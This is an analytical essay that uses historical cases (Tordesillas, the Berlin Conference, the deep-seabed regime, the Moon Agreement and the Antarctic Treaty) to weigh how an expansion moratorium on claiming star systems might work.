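European governments twice agreed on rules for claiming land that they had barely explored. In the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, Spain and Portugal divided up distant lands, most of which they had not yet reached. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments set conditions for new claims on the African coast. Both agreements helped rivals avoid war with one another, but they did little for the people who already lived on the land.

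### A line through an unmeasured world

After Columbus's first voyage, Pope Alexander VI granted Castile the newly found lands beyond a line 100 leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde, unless a Christian prince already ruled them. Portugal objected, for reasons historians still dispute, according to the encyclopedia entry *Tordesillas, Treaty of (1494)*. The two crowns then moved the line to 370 leagues west of Cape Verde. Spain could claim lands west of the line and Portugal lands east. The University of Groningen's *The treaty of Tordesillas June 7 1494* notes that the change gave Portugal a claim to Brazil, where a Portuguese fleet landed six years later.

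The bargain held in the Atlantic because each crown got the region it cared about most. Portugal kept the route around Africa to India, and Spain kept the islands Columbus had found. A crown that crossed the line risked losing as much on its own side as it could gain on the other. The line's position was vague, since the treaty didn't say which of the Cape Verde islands to measure from and sailors had no reliable way to find their longitude. The treaty called for a joint expedition to fix the line within ten months, but the expedition never sailed.

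Other governments had not agreed to the division and got nothing from it. Francis I of France reportedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that denied him a share of the world. French, English and later Dutch ships sailed to the Americas and Asia anyway, and Spain and Portugal could not police whole oceans to stop them.

The treaty also left unsettled how to divide the far side of the globe. According to the Habele Institute's introduction to the treaty, Portugal overlooked how moving the line might affect Asia if the line continued around the world. The extra 270 leagues came to about 15 degrees of longitude, which Portugal would gain in the Atlantic but lose on the other side. The Moluccas, then the world's only source of cloves, lay close to where the extended line would fall. Portuguese ships reached them from the west in 1512, and the survivors of Magellan's Spanish expedition arrived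 from the east in 1521. Each crown said the islands were in its half. Experts from both sides met in 1524 but could not agree where the line ran, and Spanish and Portuguese crews were soon fighting in the islands.

The Treaty of Zaragoza settled the dispute in 1529. Charles V of Spain sold his claim to the Moluccas to Portugal for 350,000 ducats, with an option to buy it back, and the two crowns drew a new line 17 degrees east of the islands. Modern measurements put the Moluccas about six degrees inside Portugal's original half, so Portugal had paid for islands already on its side. Spain later colonised the Philippines, which were on Portugal's side of both lines.

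Dividing the stars in advance would cause less trouble over measurement, because astronomers know the positions of nearby stars far better than anyone knew longitude in 1494. But nobody knows what most star systems contain, so shares that look equal on a map could turn out very unequal. The parties would need some way to trade or revise them, as Spain and Portugal did at Zaragoza.

### What the Berlin Conference decided

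Before the 1870s, Europeans in Africa lived mainly on the coasts, according to van der Linden's *The Acquisition of Africa (1870–1914)* (2017). Traders and missionaries often asked for help to expand inland, but their governments did not want to pay to run large territories of uncertain value. That changed in the early 1880s, when France, Portugal and King Leopold II of Belgium began competing for the mouth of the Congo. Germany and France then organised a conference in Berlin to deal with trade on the Congo, shipping on the Congo and the Niger, and the formalities for new claims on the coast.

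Article 34 of the conference's General Act required a government that took new land on the African coast, or set up a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they could make claims of their own. Article 35 required governments to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and, where it applied, freedom of trade and transit. Article 35 is usually cited as the source of the rule of effective occupation, under which a territorial claim counts only if the claimant exercises real authority there.

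Both articles applied only to new possessions on the coast, where little land remained unclaimed, and set no conditions for claiming the interior. *Between law and history* (Craven 2015) explains that Britain also kept protectorates out of Article 35. In a protectorate, at least in theory, a local ruler kept his country but gave up control of its foreign relations. A government could therefore declare a protectorate without sending anyone to run it. The historian Sybil Crowe, whom Craven quotes, thought the guarantees amounted to "little more than a simple promise to notify" others after taking the land.

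The conference did not divide Africa either. The main exception was the Congo, where agreements made during the conference gave first borders to Leopold's private association, which became the Congo Free State later that year. *Endogenous Colonial Borders* (Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, 2024) traced the history of all 107 borders between African colonies. The median border first appeared in 1891 and took its final form in 1908.

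### Whether effective occupation sped up the scramble

According to the archive of the German Federal Foreign Office, which gives a common account, the conference led governments to extend their rule from the coast deep into the continent, because raising a flag no longer secured a claim. On this account, a government with only a paper claim had to send officials and troops before a rival did.

The dates are consistent with this. A widely repeated estimate is that Europeans controlled about 10 per cent of Africa in 1870 and almost 90 per cent by 1914. Paine and his colleagues calculated from historical maps that Europeans claimed 56 per cent of the land within 300 kilometres of the coast and 22 per cent of the interior in 1887. Europeans claimed 83 and 58 per cent by 1895, and 90 per cent of the interior by 1902. These figures measure claims, and actual control often came much later.

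Governments also lost land, or nearly lost it, because they had nobody there. Leopold's maps put mineral-rich Katanga inside the Congo Free State, but he had no officials there in 1890, when the British South Africa Company sent agents to win over its ruler, Msiri. Leopold then sent his own expeditions. In December 1891 a member of one killed Msiri, and the Free State took the territory. Portugal claimed what are now Malawi and Zimbabwe on the basis of early exploration, but British missionaries and settlers had moved in. After a British ultimatum, Portugal signed away most of its claim in 1891.

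But all these places were in the interior, where Article 35 did not apply. Governments still cited occupation to support their claims there, and this worked best when backed by force. In 1898 a small French expedition under Jean-Baptiste Marchand reached Fashoda on the upper Nile before the British, and France claimed the area by effective occupation. A much larger Anglo-Egyptian force then arrived, and France withdrew. According to *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025), Marchand's party was never meant to resist an attack. He had expected Britain to respond by calling a conference that would let France stay.

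The race had also begun before the Berlin Conference met. France ratified a treaty with a ruler on the Congo in 1882, and Germany proclaimed protectorates over Togoland and Cameroon in July 1884. Craven quotes the historian Thomas Pakenham's verdict that "The Scramble had precipitated Berlin." He adds that the prospect of a conference encouraged governments to extend their claims to strengthen their negotiating position. While the delegates were meeting, a British explorer was collecting treaties in what is now northern Nigeria, and a German explorer was doing the same in East Africa.

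The strongest evidence against the usual account is that the racers were collecting treaties. British agents signed an average of 0.9 treaties a year with African rulers between 1808 and 1883, and 59 a year between 1884 and 1893. Paine and colleagues found that governments accepted treaties as proof of a claim, even though a treaty rarely meant that anyone was administering the land. If effective occupation had governed the race, the agents would have needed officials and police stations. A treaty covered all the land a ruler controlled, so one signature from the head of a large state could secure a vast area.

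Two other doctrines reduced the need to occupy. Under the hinterland doctrine, whoever held a coast could claim the land behind it. Governments also agreed on spheres of influence, each promising not to interfere in the other's. Britain made such agreements with France in 1889, Germany in 1890 and Portugal in 1891. By 1894 such agreements had allocated most of Africa's interior outside the Sahara, though no European official had ever visited much of the allocated land.

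Historians have proposed many other causes for the scramble, including the search for markets and raw materials, nationalism, rivalries within Europe and new technology. Exaggerated reports of the Congo's wealth also made governments afraid of missing out. Nobody can measure the effect of the rule on its own, because no similar continent went through the same decades without a Berlin Conference. Article 35 probably did little to speed up the scramble, because it covered little land and governments easily avoided it. Governments probably hurried more because they expected claims to be settled soon. Talks about a space moratorium could have the same effect if governments thought that anything they launched or announced before the signing date would strengthen their claims.

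### When presence earns title

Presence became more important in later disputes. In 1906 an American general visited Palmas, a small island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies, and the American and Dutch governments found that they both claimed it. The award in the United Nations' *Island of Palmas case* (1928) sets out their arguments. The United States, to which Spain had ceded the Philippines in 1898, relied mainly on Spain's discovery of the island. The Netherlands relied on agreements with local princes and on authority it said it had exercised since at least 1677. The arbitrator gave the island to the Netherlands. As the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Island of Palmas (or Miangas)* summarises his reasoning, established Dutch authority outweighed a very old discovery that no occupation had followed.

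A government that wanted to keep a distant star under such a rule would have to send something there. It might not have to send much, because an empty place has nobody to govern. In 1931 another arbitrator awarded Clipperton, an uninhabited Pacific island, to France instead of Mexico. A French naval officer had proclaimed sovereignty from a ship off the island in 1858, and France had left nobody behind. If the same reasoning applied to an empty star system, one small probe might be enough for title, and effective occupation would amount to first possession. Requiring a large industry there would avoid that problem, but it would reward whoever used up the system's resources fastest.

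A presence rule also gives a lot of power to whoever is on the spot. In 1885 Russian troops attacked an Afghan force near Panjdeh, where Russia and Britain had agreed on only a vague border. Goettlich thinks that local officers probably acted without orders, but the clash brought the two empires close to war. They avoided it partly by finishing a survey of the border, so that officers who crossed it could no longer say they hadn't known where it was. Governments would have even less control over a probe so distant that radio signals took years to reach it.

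Goettlich finds that no European state conquered land from another's formally established colony between 1815 and 1914. He credits shared legal rules and a belief that Europeans owed one another "civilised" treatment, though he acknowledges that peace in Europe between colonial rivals also helped. This restraint saved many lives, but it also made early claims more valuable, because whoever claimed land first could expect to keep it without defending it against other Europeans. A treaty that banned attacks on settlements around other stars would have the same side effect unless it also restricted who could found them.

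### When notice earns title

Giving notice of a claim takes less effort than occupying territory, so a rule based on notice discourages wasteful settlement but encourages people to claim too much. The treaty rush shows how quickly paper claims can multiply when each requires only an agent's journey. Claiming stars wouldn't require even a journey, because a government could copy out a catalogue and claim everything in it.

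Notice is still useful if it gives others a chance to object and does not itself create a right. Article 34 of the Berlin Act was partly meant to give others that chance, but it required notice only when a state took land or afterward. That was tolerable in Africa, where a claimant could still withdraw, as France later did from Fashoda. Notice that late would be useless for a settling probe that nobody could recall. A moratorium would need to require notice well before launch, with enough detail for other governments to inspect the craft.

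The Berlin delegates also tried to make territory in the Congo basin less profitable to take. They banned trade monopolies and import duties there, so a government that took land would bear the cost of running it without the usual income. This resembles Haddock's advice to remove the reward for arriving early. Craven argues that the ban backfired. Leopold took the territory anyway, ran short of money and obtained permission for a 10 per cent import duty. In 1891 his government declared all "vacant" land, ivory and rubber to be state property, and forced people to work as a form of tax. Colonial governments elsewhere also used forced labour, so the limits on duties cannot fully explain it. But the case shows that a ban on profit has little effect when the occupier controls the only police. Other governments eventually put pressure on Leopold, and Belgium took over the Congo in 1908, 23 years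 after the conference.

### Those left out of the bargain

Latecomers tend to attack rules that favour those who came first. England and France ignored the line of 1494. In Berlin, Germany was new to Africa and pressed for a strict version of effective occupation, while Britain, which held many of its claims only lightly, resisted it, according to Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference*. If the few countries now able to reach deep space divided it among themselves, a country that developed the technology later would have good reason to argue that unoccupied shares were open to anyone. The arbitrator in the Palmas case accepted that neighbours could agree on limits even in barely explored country, but in the passage that Simon Fraser University reproduces, he said only that each could keep the other out. An agreement between two governments gave them no right to exclude a third.

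Africans were not represented at the Berlin Conference. The organisers did not invite Zanzibar, although the main European powers recognised it as fully sovereign. John Kasson, an American delegate, proposed requiring governments to get the voluntary consent of the people whose land they took, unless those people had provoked the aggression. The General Act left out this requirement but included a promise to watch over the "preservation of the native tribes", which the tribes had no way to enforce.

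African rulers still influenced the result, because Europeans needed their treaties and knowledge. To prove how far a claim extended, a European government had to find out how far the ruler's authority reached. Paine and colleagues found that existing political frontiers, mostly those of African states, directly affected 62 per cent of colonial borders. When German officials learned that the kingdom of Rwanda extended west of the straight line they had agreed with the Congo Free State, they pressed to move the border to Lake Kivu and the Ruzizi river. They wanted more territory, but the new border also kept more of the kingdom together. Peoples without large states had less influence, and Europeans divided many of them.

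Nobody knows whether anything lives around the nearest stars. If something does, it will probably be unable to sign treaties, and the settlers' machines may hold the only record of what was there before they landed. Before the first probe leaves, any rule for claiming other star systems should therefore exclude those with life, and it should not rely on the claimant alone to report whether it found any.

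## Common-heritage rules for the seabed and the Moon

In 1969 the United Nations General Assembly declared that nobody should mine the deep seabed until an international regime governed the mining, a rule much like the expansion moratorium. Nobody has mined it commercially yet, probably because metals from land were cheaper, and the United States is now preparing to license mining on its own authority. The Moon Agreement of 1979 promised a similar regime for the resources of the Solar System, but no country that has landed a spacecraft on the Moon has ratified it.

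### A halt without the countries that could mine

The deep ocean floor is scattered with polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps of rock that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. In the 1960s, forecasters expected them to yield enormous wealth. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the General Assembly to make the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, meaning that it would belong to humanity as a whole and be managed internationally for everyone's benefit. According to *International Seabed Authority Brief Summary* (2021), he wanted to stop technologically advanced countries from colonising the seabed and monopolising its minerals. Supporters of an expansion moratorium have much the same fear about the stars.

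The moratorium that the UN General Assembly (1969) adopted two years later was to apply until a regime existed. States and private persons were "bound to refrain from all activities of exploitation", and nobody was to recognise a claim to any part of the area or its resources. Exploration remained free. The resolution passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed*, 1969). The United States and the Soviet Union both voted against it. Despite the word "bound", it had no legal force, because resolutions of this kind are only recommendations. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Introduction to Part XI of UNCLOS and the 1994 Agreement* (2022), the moratorium had little practical impact.

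American delegates also warned that coastal states would enlarge their own zones to exempt more seabed from the moratorium, since nobody had settled where national jurisdiction ended. Coastal states did claim zones 200 nautical miles wide over the next decade, but they wanted the fish and the oil anyway, so the moratorium may have had little effect on their claims.

A year later, the UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) called the seabed common heritage, barred everyone from appropriating it and ruled out rights "incompatible with the international regime to be established". That regime would govern all mining, but the declaration did not forbid mining in the meantime. The opposition disappeared once the explicit halt was dropped, and the declaration passed by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions.

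Developing countries maintained that mining had to wait for the regime. Some industrial countries replied that mining was one of the freedoms of the high seas, like fishing. In 1974 an American company, Deepsea Ventures, sent the Secretary of State a claim to exclusive mining rights over 60,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor. The State Department declined to recognise it, and so did other governments. But companies kept exploring, and in 1978 one consortium raised about 800 tonnes of nodules in a trial. Governments found it easier to refuse to recognise a claim than to stop their own companies from working. Mining was respectable enough that the CIA used it as a cover story in 1974, when it raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine with a ship that was supposedly collecting nodules for the businessman Howard Hughes.

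The moratorium probably contributed little to the lack of commercial mining since then. Metal prices were weak for much of the 1980s and 1990s, and nobody had shown that lifting nodules from several kilometres down could be profitable. Uncertainty about who would own the nodules may also have discouraged lenders, but it came mostly from the dispute over the regime and would have existed without the moratorium.

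### The price of bringing in the industrial states

Governments negotiated the seabed regime from 1973 to 1982, as part of a treaty covering almost every use of the sea. A 1977 draft gave control of seabed mining to an international Authority with its own mining company, the Enterprise, which would distribute profits to developing states. Members of Congress responded with bills to license American miners unilaterally (Nelson 2022, *Howard Hughes and the Strange Legal History of the Ocean Floor*).

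One of these became the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. Congress presented it as an interim measure until a treaty took effect. The act disclaimed sovereignty over the seabed and allowed no commercial mining before 1988, so the United States accepted a moratorium, but one it had written itself, with a fixed end date. Other industrial countries passed similar laws. In 1984 eight of them, including the United States, Japan, West Germany and the United Kingdom, agreed to keep out of one another's sites.

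The Convention on the Law of the Sea, finished in 1982, contains the seabed rules in Part XI. The United States and three other countries voted against it, and 17 abstained. The International Seabed Authority (2022) attributes the rejection by the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom mainly to unresolved ideological disputes over Part XI. President Reagan accepted most of the rest of the treaty. By the early 1990s the Convention was close to the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect, but hardly any were from industrial countries, so the Authority would have opened without the countries that had the money and equipment to mine the seabed.

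The Secretary-General therefore began informal talks in 1990, which led to a second treaty amending the first. The table draws on Oxman's *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (1994), which sets the American objections beside the answers to them.

| American objection to Part XI | Answer in the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|
| An assembly with one vote per country would set policy | On most matters the Assembly can only accept the Council's recommendations or send them back |
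| The United States had no guaranteed seat on the Council | A seat for the country with the largest economy in 1994 |
| The Authority would limit how much miners produced | Dropped |
| Miners had to transfer technology to the Enterprise and developing countries | Replaced by a general duty to cooperate |
| The Authority could choose among qualified applicants | First come, first served |
| Governments had to finance a mine for the Enterprise | Dropped |
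| A later conference could amend the rules without American consent | Dropped |

The General Assembly adopted the agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Developing countries had given up most of what they had won in 1982. Compromise was easier because commercial mining was no longer expected until the next century, so less was at stake.

Yet the United States, which gained most from these changes, never joined. It signed the agreement the day after its adoption, and the president sent both treaties to the Senate, which has never voted on them. Opponents still describe the regime as a Cold War relic that the 1994 changes did not fix, as in the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention*. If drafters of a space moratorium have to weaken it to win over a reluctant power, they should make the concessions depend on that power's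 ratification, because the United States got almost everything it had asked for without having to join.

The settlement also rewarded companies that had started early. Under the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), a company that had already done substantial work counted as financially and technically qualified if its government certified that it had spent $30 million on research and exploration, at least a tenth of it on the site it wanted. This protected American consortia that had invested under American law. Russia abstained in the vote because it thought the terms for early investors favoured the United States. A space moratorium with similar terms would encourage companies to build probes while it lasted, in the hope of better treatment when it ended.

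### How the Authority hands out sites

The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, has about 170 members. All of them belong to its Assembly, and 36 sit on its Council, which approves contracts on the advice of a Legal and Technical Commission. A company needs a member state to sponsor it. An exploration contract gives the company exclusive rights to one site for 15 years, and the company can ask for extensions of up to five years each, for instance if metal prices do not yet justify mining. The Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts by July 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

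The Authority has to accept qualified applicants in the order they apply, so first possession still determines who gets which site. Racing to apply costs less than racing to occupy a site, since a company can win by filing an application without starting to mine. But extensions allow a company to hold a site for decades without producing anything.

Half of what an applicant finds goes into a reserve for the Enterprise and developing countries. Under the original scheme for nodules, the applicant proposes an area big enough for two mines, divides it into two parts of equal estimated value and hands over its data on both. The Authority then picks the part it will reserve. An applicant who doesn't know which part it will keep has good reason to divide fairly. Prior division of the stars could use the same method to help make shares equal in value, since shares of equal size may differ greatly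 in value. The method would work only if someone had surveyed the star systems first and could not hide what they found.

The reserve has not always served its purpose. NORI and TOML, two subsidiaries of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, hold exploration contracts for reserved areas because Nauru and Tonga sponsor them. The two countries can expect fees and royalties, but most of the profit would go to foreign shareholders. If a rule set aside star systems for countries without space programmes, those countries could likewise end up sponsoring foreign companies that keep most of the profit.

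Sharing benefits was the main point of calling the seabed common heritage, but nobody can yet judge how well this works because the Authority has no mining royalties to distribute. Its members still have to decide whether to pay any royalties to countries under a formula that favours poorer ones or put them into a global fund.

### Nauru and the two-year rule

The 1994 agreement left the detailed mining rules, known as the mining code, for later. The United States had worried that the Authority could block mining by never writing the rules, so the agreement lets any member start a deadline. If a state says that one of its companies intends to apply for a mining contract, the Council must finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application under whatever rules and principles exist.

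The deadline matters because of the Council's voting rules. The Council adopts the mining code by consensus, so any one of its 36 members can block it, but a mining application is much harder to stop. Once the Commission recommends an application, it is normally approved automatically after 60 days unless two-thirds of the Council vote to reject it, including a majority in each chamber. The chambers are groups of members with a common interest, such as the main consumers of the metals or the main investors in seabed mining, and some have only four members. Oxman says that three states in a four-member chamber could save an application, but under the agreement's wording two would be enough, since the other two would not be a majority. Members who block the code therefore cannot count on a moratorium, and mining might go ahead with hardly any rules.

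In June 2021 Nauru, an island state of about 12,000 people, invoked the rule on behalf of NORI. The deadline passed in July 2023 without a code, but NORI had not applied, so the Council had nothing to approve. Members disagreed about whether "consider and provisionally approve" would have obliged them to approve an application, and they have never settled the question. They aimed to finish the code in 2025 but did not. In July 2026 the Council postponed the rules again and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The Authority's annual session ended without agreement on a code, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026).

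Nauru's move also strengthened the opposition. Singh, Jaeckel and Ardron (2025) report in *A Pause or Moratorium for Deep Seabed Mining in the Area* that calls for a pause increased dramatically afterwards. They counted 32 opposing states in August 2024, of which 25 wanted a precautionary pause, six a moratorium and one, France, a ban. By July 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns against the mining, put the number at more than 40, or roughly a quarter of the Authority's members. In 1969 the argument had been about who would get the minerals. These governments mostly worry about damage to life on the seabed, which scientists knew very little about in the 1970s. Supporters of delaying to learn more can cite this change, since mining in the 1970s would have started without that knowledge.

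The two-year rule let one small state and one company set the Authority's agenda, though it did not force a decision. It might have worked as intended if NORI had applied in 2023, but its parent company instead turned to a government that did not need the Authority's permission.

### Permits from outside the Authority

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under the 1980 act, including for international waters. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within a week. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) makes the decision, and in August 2026 it published the company's combined application for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit (The Metals Company, *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License*, 2026). Conservation groups sued in September over an earlier step, arguing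 that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

In November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Other companies are following it. In June NOAA found an exploration application from Deep Sea Minerals Corp. in "substantial compliance" with the act (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). On 4 December Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026) announced that NOAA had found the application fully compliant.

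At the end of 2022 the Authority called the absence of unilateral claims to mine sites an important sign of its success, although Lockheed Martin still held two American exploration licences from the 1980s. By October 2026 the areas that companies sought under American law rivalled the Authority's own licences in size, according to Mongabay's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. The regime had looked effective for almost 30 years, but during that time nobody could make money by leaving it. A space moratorium would also be easy to keep at first, because nobody can yet build a probe capable of settling space. Even decades of perfect compliance would therefore show very little about whether the moratorium would hold once somebody can.

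American officials rely on the old argument that mining is a freedom of the high seas for any country that has not agreed otherwise. Members of the Authority answer that the common heritage principle has become binding on everyone. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, sets aside ownership and argues that customary law already obliges the United States to prevent pollution and to assess environmental damage before it licenses a mine. Mining stirs up sediment that drifts beyond the licensed area. This argument would be harder to use against a settling probe, because the probe might harm only people who wanted to arrive later.

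The Metals Company has meanwhile kept its ties to the Authority. Its subsidiaries NORI and TOML brought a case against the Authority, the first contentious case ever heard by the Seabed Disputes Chamber. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes it as the first judicial test of how far the Authority's discretion goes. The same corporate group is defending its rights inside the regime while seeking a permit outside it. A moratorium could discourage this with a rule that a company loses its place in any later allocation if it, or another company with the same owner, applies for a launch licence outside the system.

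### What the Moon Agreement promised

Diplomats negotiated the Moon Agreement in the same years as Part XI and borrowed its central idea. *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 text, noted that the two negotiations raised similar legal problems. The General Assembly adopted the agreement without a vote in December 1979, and it took effect in 1984, after five ratifications. It covers the Moon and the other bodies of the Solar System except Earth.

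Article 11 of the Moon Agreement declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Nobody may own the surface, the ground beneath it or resources "in place". The parties commit to setting up an international regime for mining when it "is about to become feasible". That regime should share the benefits fairly among the parties, with special consideration for developing countries and for those that contributed to exploring the Moon. The agreement creates no equivalent of the International Seabed Authority and no voting rules, and it does not specify who decides when mining is nearly feasible. The General Assembly reviewed the agreement in 1994 and took no action.

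Lawyers have disagreed ever since about whether the parties may mine before the regime exists. Those who say mining must wait cite Article 6, which lets the parties collect samples and use lunar material to support their missions. They argue that this permission would hardly be necessary if the parties could already take whatever they liked, and that fair sharing is impossible until the shares are agreed. Those who say mining may begin earlier reply that the agreement contains no explicit halt, although its drafters could have copied the 1969 wording. They add that the phrase "in place" suggests that material can become property once someone has dug it up. The American delegation told the UN space committee in 1979 that the text imposed no moratorium, and that pilot mines would be needed to find out whether mining was feasible.

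The second reading seems slightly stronger, because states do not usually lose a freedom by implication. But both are reasonable, and the ambiguity probably made the text easier to adopt, as it had with the 1970 seabed declaration. An explicit ban on probes sent to settle space would get fewer votes than a vaguer one, but with the vaguer one, the first probe would leave before governments had agreed on what they had banned.

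### Why so few countries joined

In the United States, opposition came from the L5 Society, a group of space settlement enthusiasts. It hired Leigh Ratiner, a lawyer who had worked on the American side of the seabed negotiations, to lobby against the agreement. The society argued that common heritage would do to space what Part XI was about to do to the ocean, and that no company would invest under rules that a majority of other countries would write later. The two leading members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Frank Church and Jacob Javits, urged the State Department not to sign. President Carter's government set the agreement aside, and no later president has taken it up. In his 2020 order on space resources, Trump told American diplomats to oppose any attempt to treat the agreement as customary law.

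The Soviet Union never signed the Moon Agreement, and neither Russia nor China has joined it. France and India signed but did not ratify. Saudi Arabia gave notice of withdrawal in January 2023, about six months after signing the Artemis Accords, and left a year later, reducing the number of parties to 17. It may have withdrawn because of the Accords, whose signatories accept resource extraction, but signing them did not require it to leave, since Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands have also signed them and remain parties to the Agreement.

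The industrial countries rejected Part XI in 1982 even though it was extremely detailed, so the vagueness of the duty to share, which critics often blame, is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They accepted Part XI after the 1994 agreement had removed much of the detail and postponed the financial terms. By then they had seats on the Council and enough votes to block decisions they disliked. The Moon Agreement offered the space powers no such protection, so they had to consider the worst regime that others might design. An extrasolar moratorium that postponed the division of shares would raise the same suspicion unless it settled early on how governments would vote.

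Fear of lost investment clearly motivated the lobbyists, but there is little sign that any was lost. No company was close to mining the Moon in 1980. American companies have been free of the agreement for more than four decades, and since 2015 US law has given them the right to own what they extract, yet commercial lunar mining has not begun. High costs and the lack of customers have mattered more than the treaty so far.

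The lack of any near-term need explains more. A government that saw no prospect of lunar mining gained nothing by ratifying. But lunar mining was just as remote when governments accepted the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation, and the 1994 seabed agreement became easier to reach as the prospect of profit receded. Remoteness seems to help when governments have some other reason to sign. The Law of the Sea Convention gave them fishing zones and rights of passage along with the seabed rules. The Moon Agreement offered little they wanted that the Outer Space Treaty had not already given them.

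The Moon Agreement's failure consists partly in the space powers' absence, but their absence also made the failure last. A country that joined without them would restrict its own companies and receive no mining proceeds, because the parties have no mines and cannot tax anyone else's. Each refusal therefore gave other countries more reason to stay out.

MacAskill's suggestion of adding an extrasolar clause to a broader space treaty fits this history, because governments could accept the clause for the sake of the rest. But the Law of the Sea Convention was also a package, and the United States has enjoyed most of its benefits since 1983 without accepting Part XI. That year, Reagan announced that the United States would follow the Convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea as customary law, and he proclaimed a 200-mile economic zone the same day. An extrasolar clause would need to come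 with benefits that outsiders cannot take for themselves, such as access to members' launch sites or markets.

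## Freezing claims without deciding them: Antarctica and the Arctic Ocean

Seven governments claim parts of Antarctica and have never settled who owns what. The Antarctic Treaty, in force since 1961, left every claim as it stood and prevented later activity from strengthening any of them, so governments have had little legal reason to race for territory. Governments later added a ban on mining, and in 2018 a different group agreed to keep commercial fishing out of the central Arctic Ocean before any had begun. None of these three agreements depends on the principle of common heritage. All have held so far, though governments would have gained little by breaking them.

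### How Article IV works

Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom had claimed territory in Antarctica before they signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. The Argentine, Chilean and British claims overlap. Other countries recognise none of the seven claims, and according to Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*, the United States and Russia maintain a "basis of claim", meaning grounds for making claims of their own.

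The Palmas award had suggested that a government could lose territory if it did not exercise authority there, so rival claimants in Antarctica set up bases and post offices and planted flags. Britain sent a secret expedition during the Second World War to establish a permanent presence (FCDO, *UK Antarctic Strategy to 2035*, 2025). In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay.

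Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961) ended the legal side of this contest. Under its first paragraph, a country that joins does not give up any claim or basis for one, or change its position on other countries' claims. Under the second, nothing done while the treaty is in force can support a claim, count against one or create sovereignty. The second paragraph also bars new claims and the enlargement of existing ones, so the parties cannot claim the large sector facing the Pacific that no government had claimed by 1959.

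A simple calculation shows why this discourages rushing. Suppose a station costs C more than its science is worth, and raises a government's chance of ending up with territory worth V by an amount Δ. Without a freeze, the government builds if ΔV > C. Under Article IV, the station helps its claim only if the treaty collapses and other governments then give weight to what stands on the ice. If the chance of that is q, building pays only if

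qΔV > C.

If q is one in 20, the freeze removes 95 per cent of the reward for rushing.

Claimants benefit too, because they no longer have to object to every intrusion. A government that stays silent while a rival builds on its land normally risks weakening its title. Under Article IV, silence doesn't weaken a claim, so Australia can tolerate Russian and Chinese stations in the sector it claims. A similar clause could help with a space moratorium. The United States and Russia disagree about whether extracting resources in space amounts to appropriation, but both could sign if, under the moratorium's terms, joining conceded nothing on that point.

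Countries still have some reasons to maintain a presence in Antarctica. The treaty gives a vote only to its original signatories and to countries that do substantial research there, and it names setting up a station as an example of such research. China had two year-round stations in 2020 and should have six by the end of 2027, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Polar Apposites*. Britain still sends annual naval patrols, partly for what the FCDO calls "sovereignty assurance". These governments may want influence now, or a stronger position if the treaty ever fails. A space moratorium that gave votes only to countries with advanced launch programmes would likewise encourage countries to build the hardware it was meant to restrain.

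### Who may look inside

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty lets any country with a vote under the treaty send inspectors anywhere in Antarctica at any time. They can inspect all stations and equipment there, as well as ships and aircraft wherever they load or unload in Antarctica. A government can carry out inspections alone, without grounds for suspicion and without going through an international agency. Governments must also announce their expeditions in advance.

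Governments still use the right to inspect. In January 2026 the United States inspected sites that included Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations, according to *第48回南極条約協議国会議（ATCM48）の結果概要について* (Japan's Ministry of the Environment, 2026). But the right does not clearly cover a ship that surveys the seabed without landing anything, and the treaty does not affect countries' rights on the high seas.

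### A mining treaty becomes a mining ban

Article IV works well for science, because a scientist does not need to own the ice to drill a core. But a mining company needs an exclusive site, and granting one looks like an act of sovereignty. Governments spent six years negotiating a way around this problem, and in June 1988 they concluded the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*. Its preamble states that any mining regime must be acceptable both to countries that claim territory and to those that recognise no claims. The convention would have allowed mining under strict controls, and a commission could have opened an area to exploration only by consensus.

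The convention could take effect only if all seven claimants joined, which gave each a veto meant to protect its interests in mining. In 1989 Australia and France blocked the convention by deciding not to join. Its negotiators had assumed that mining might be compatible with protecting the environment, but this was increasingly in doubt, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. The wreck of the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska that March had also shown the damage oil could do to a cold coast.

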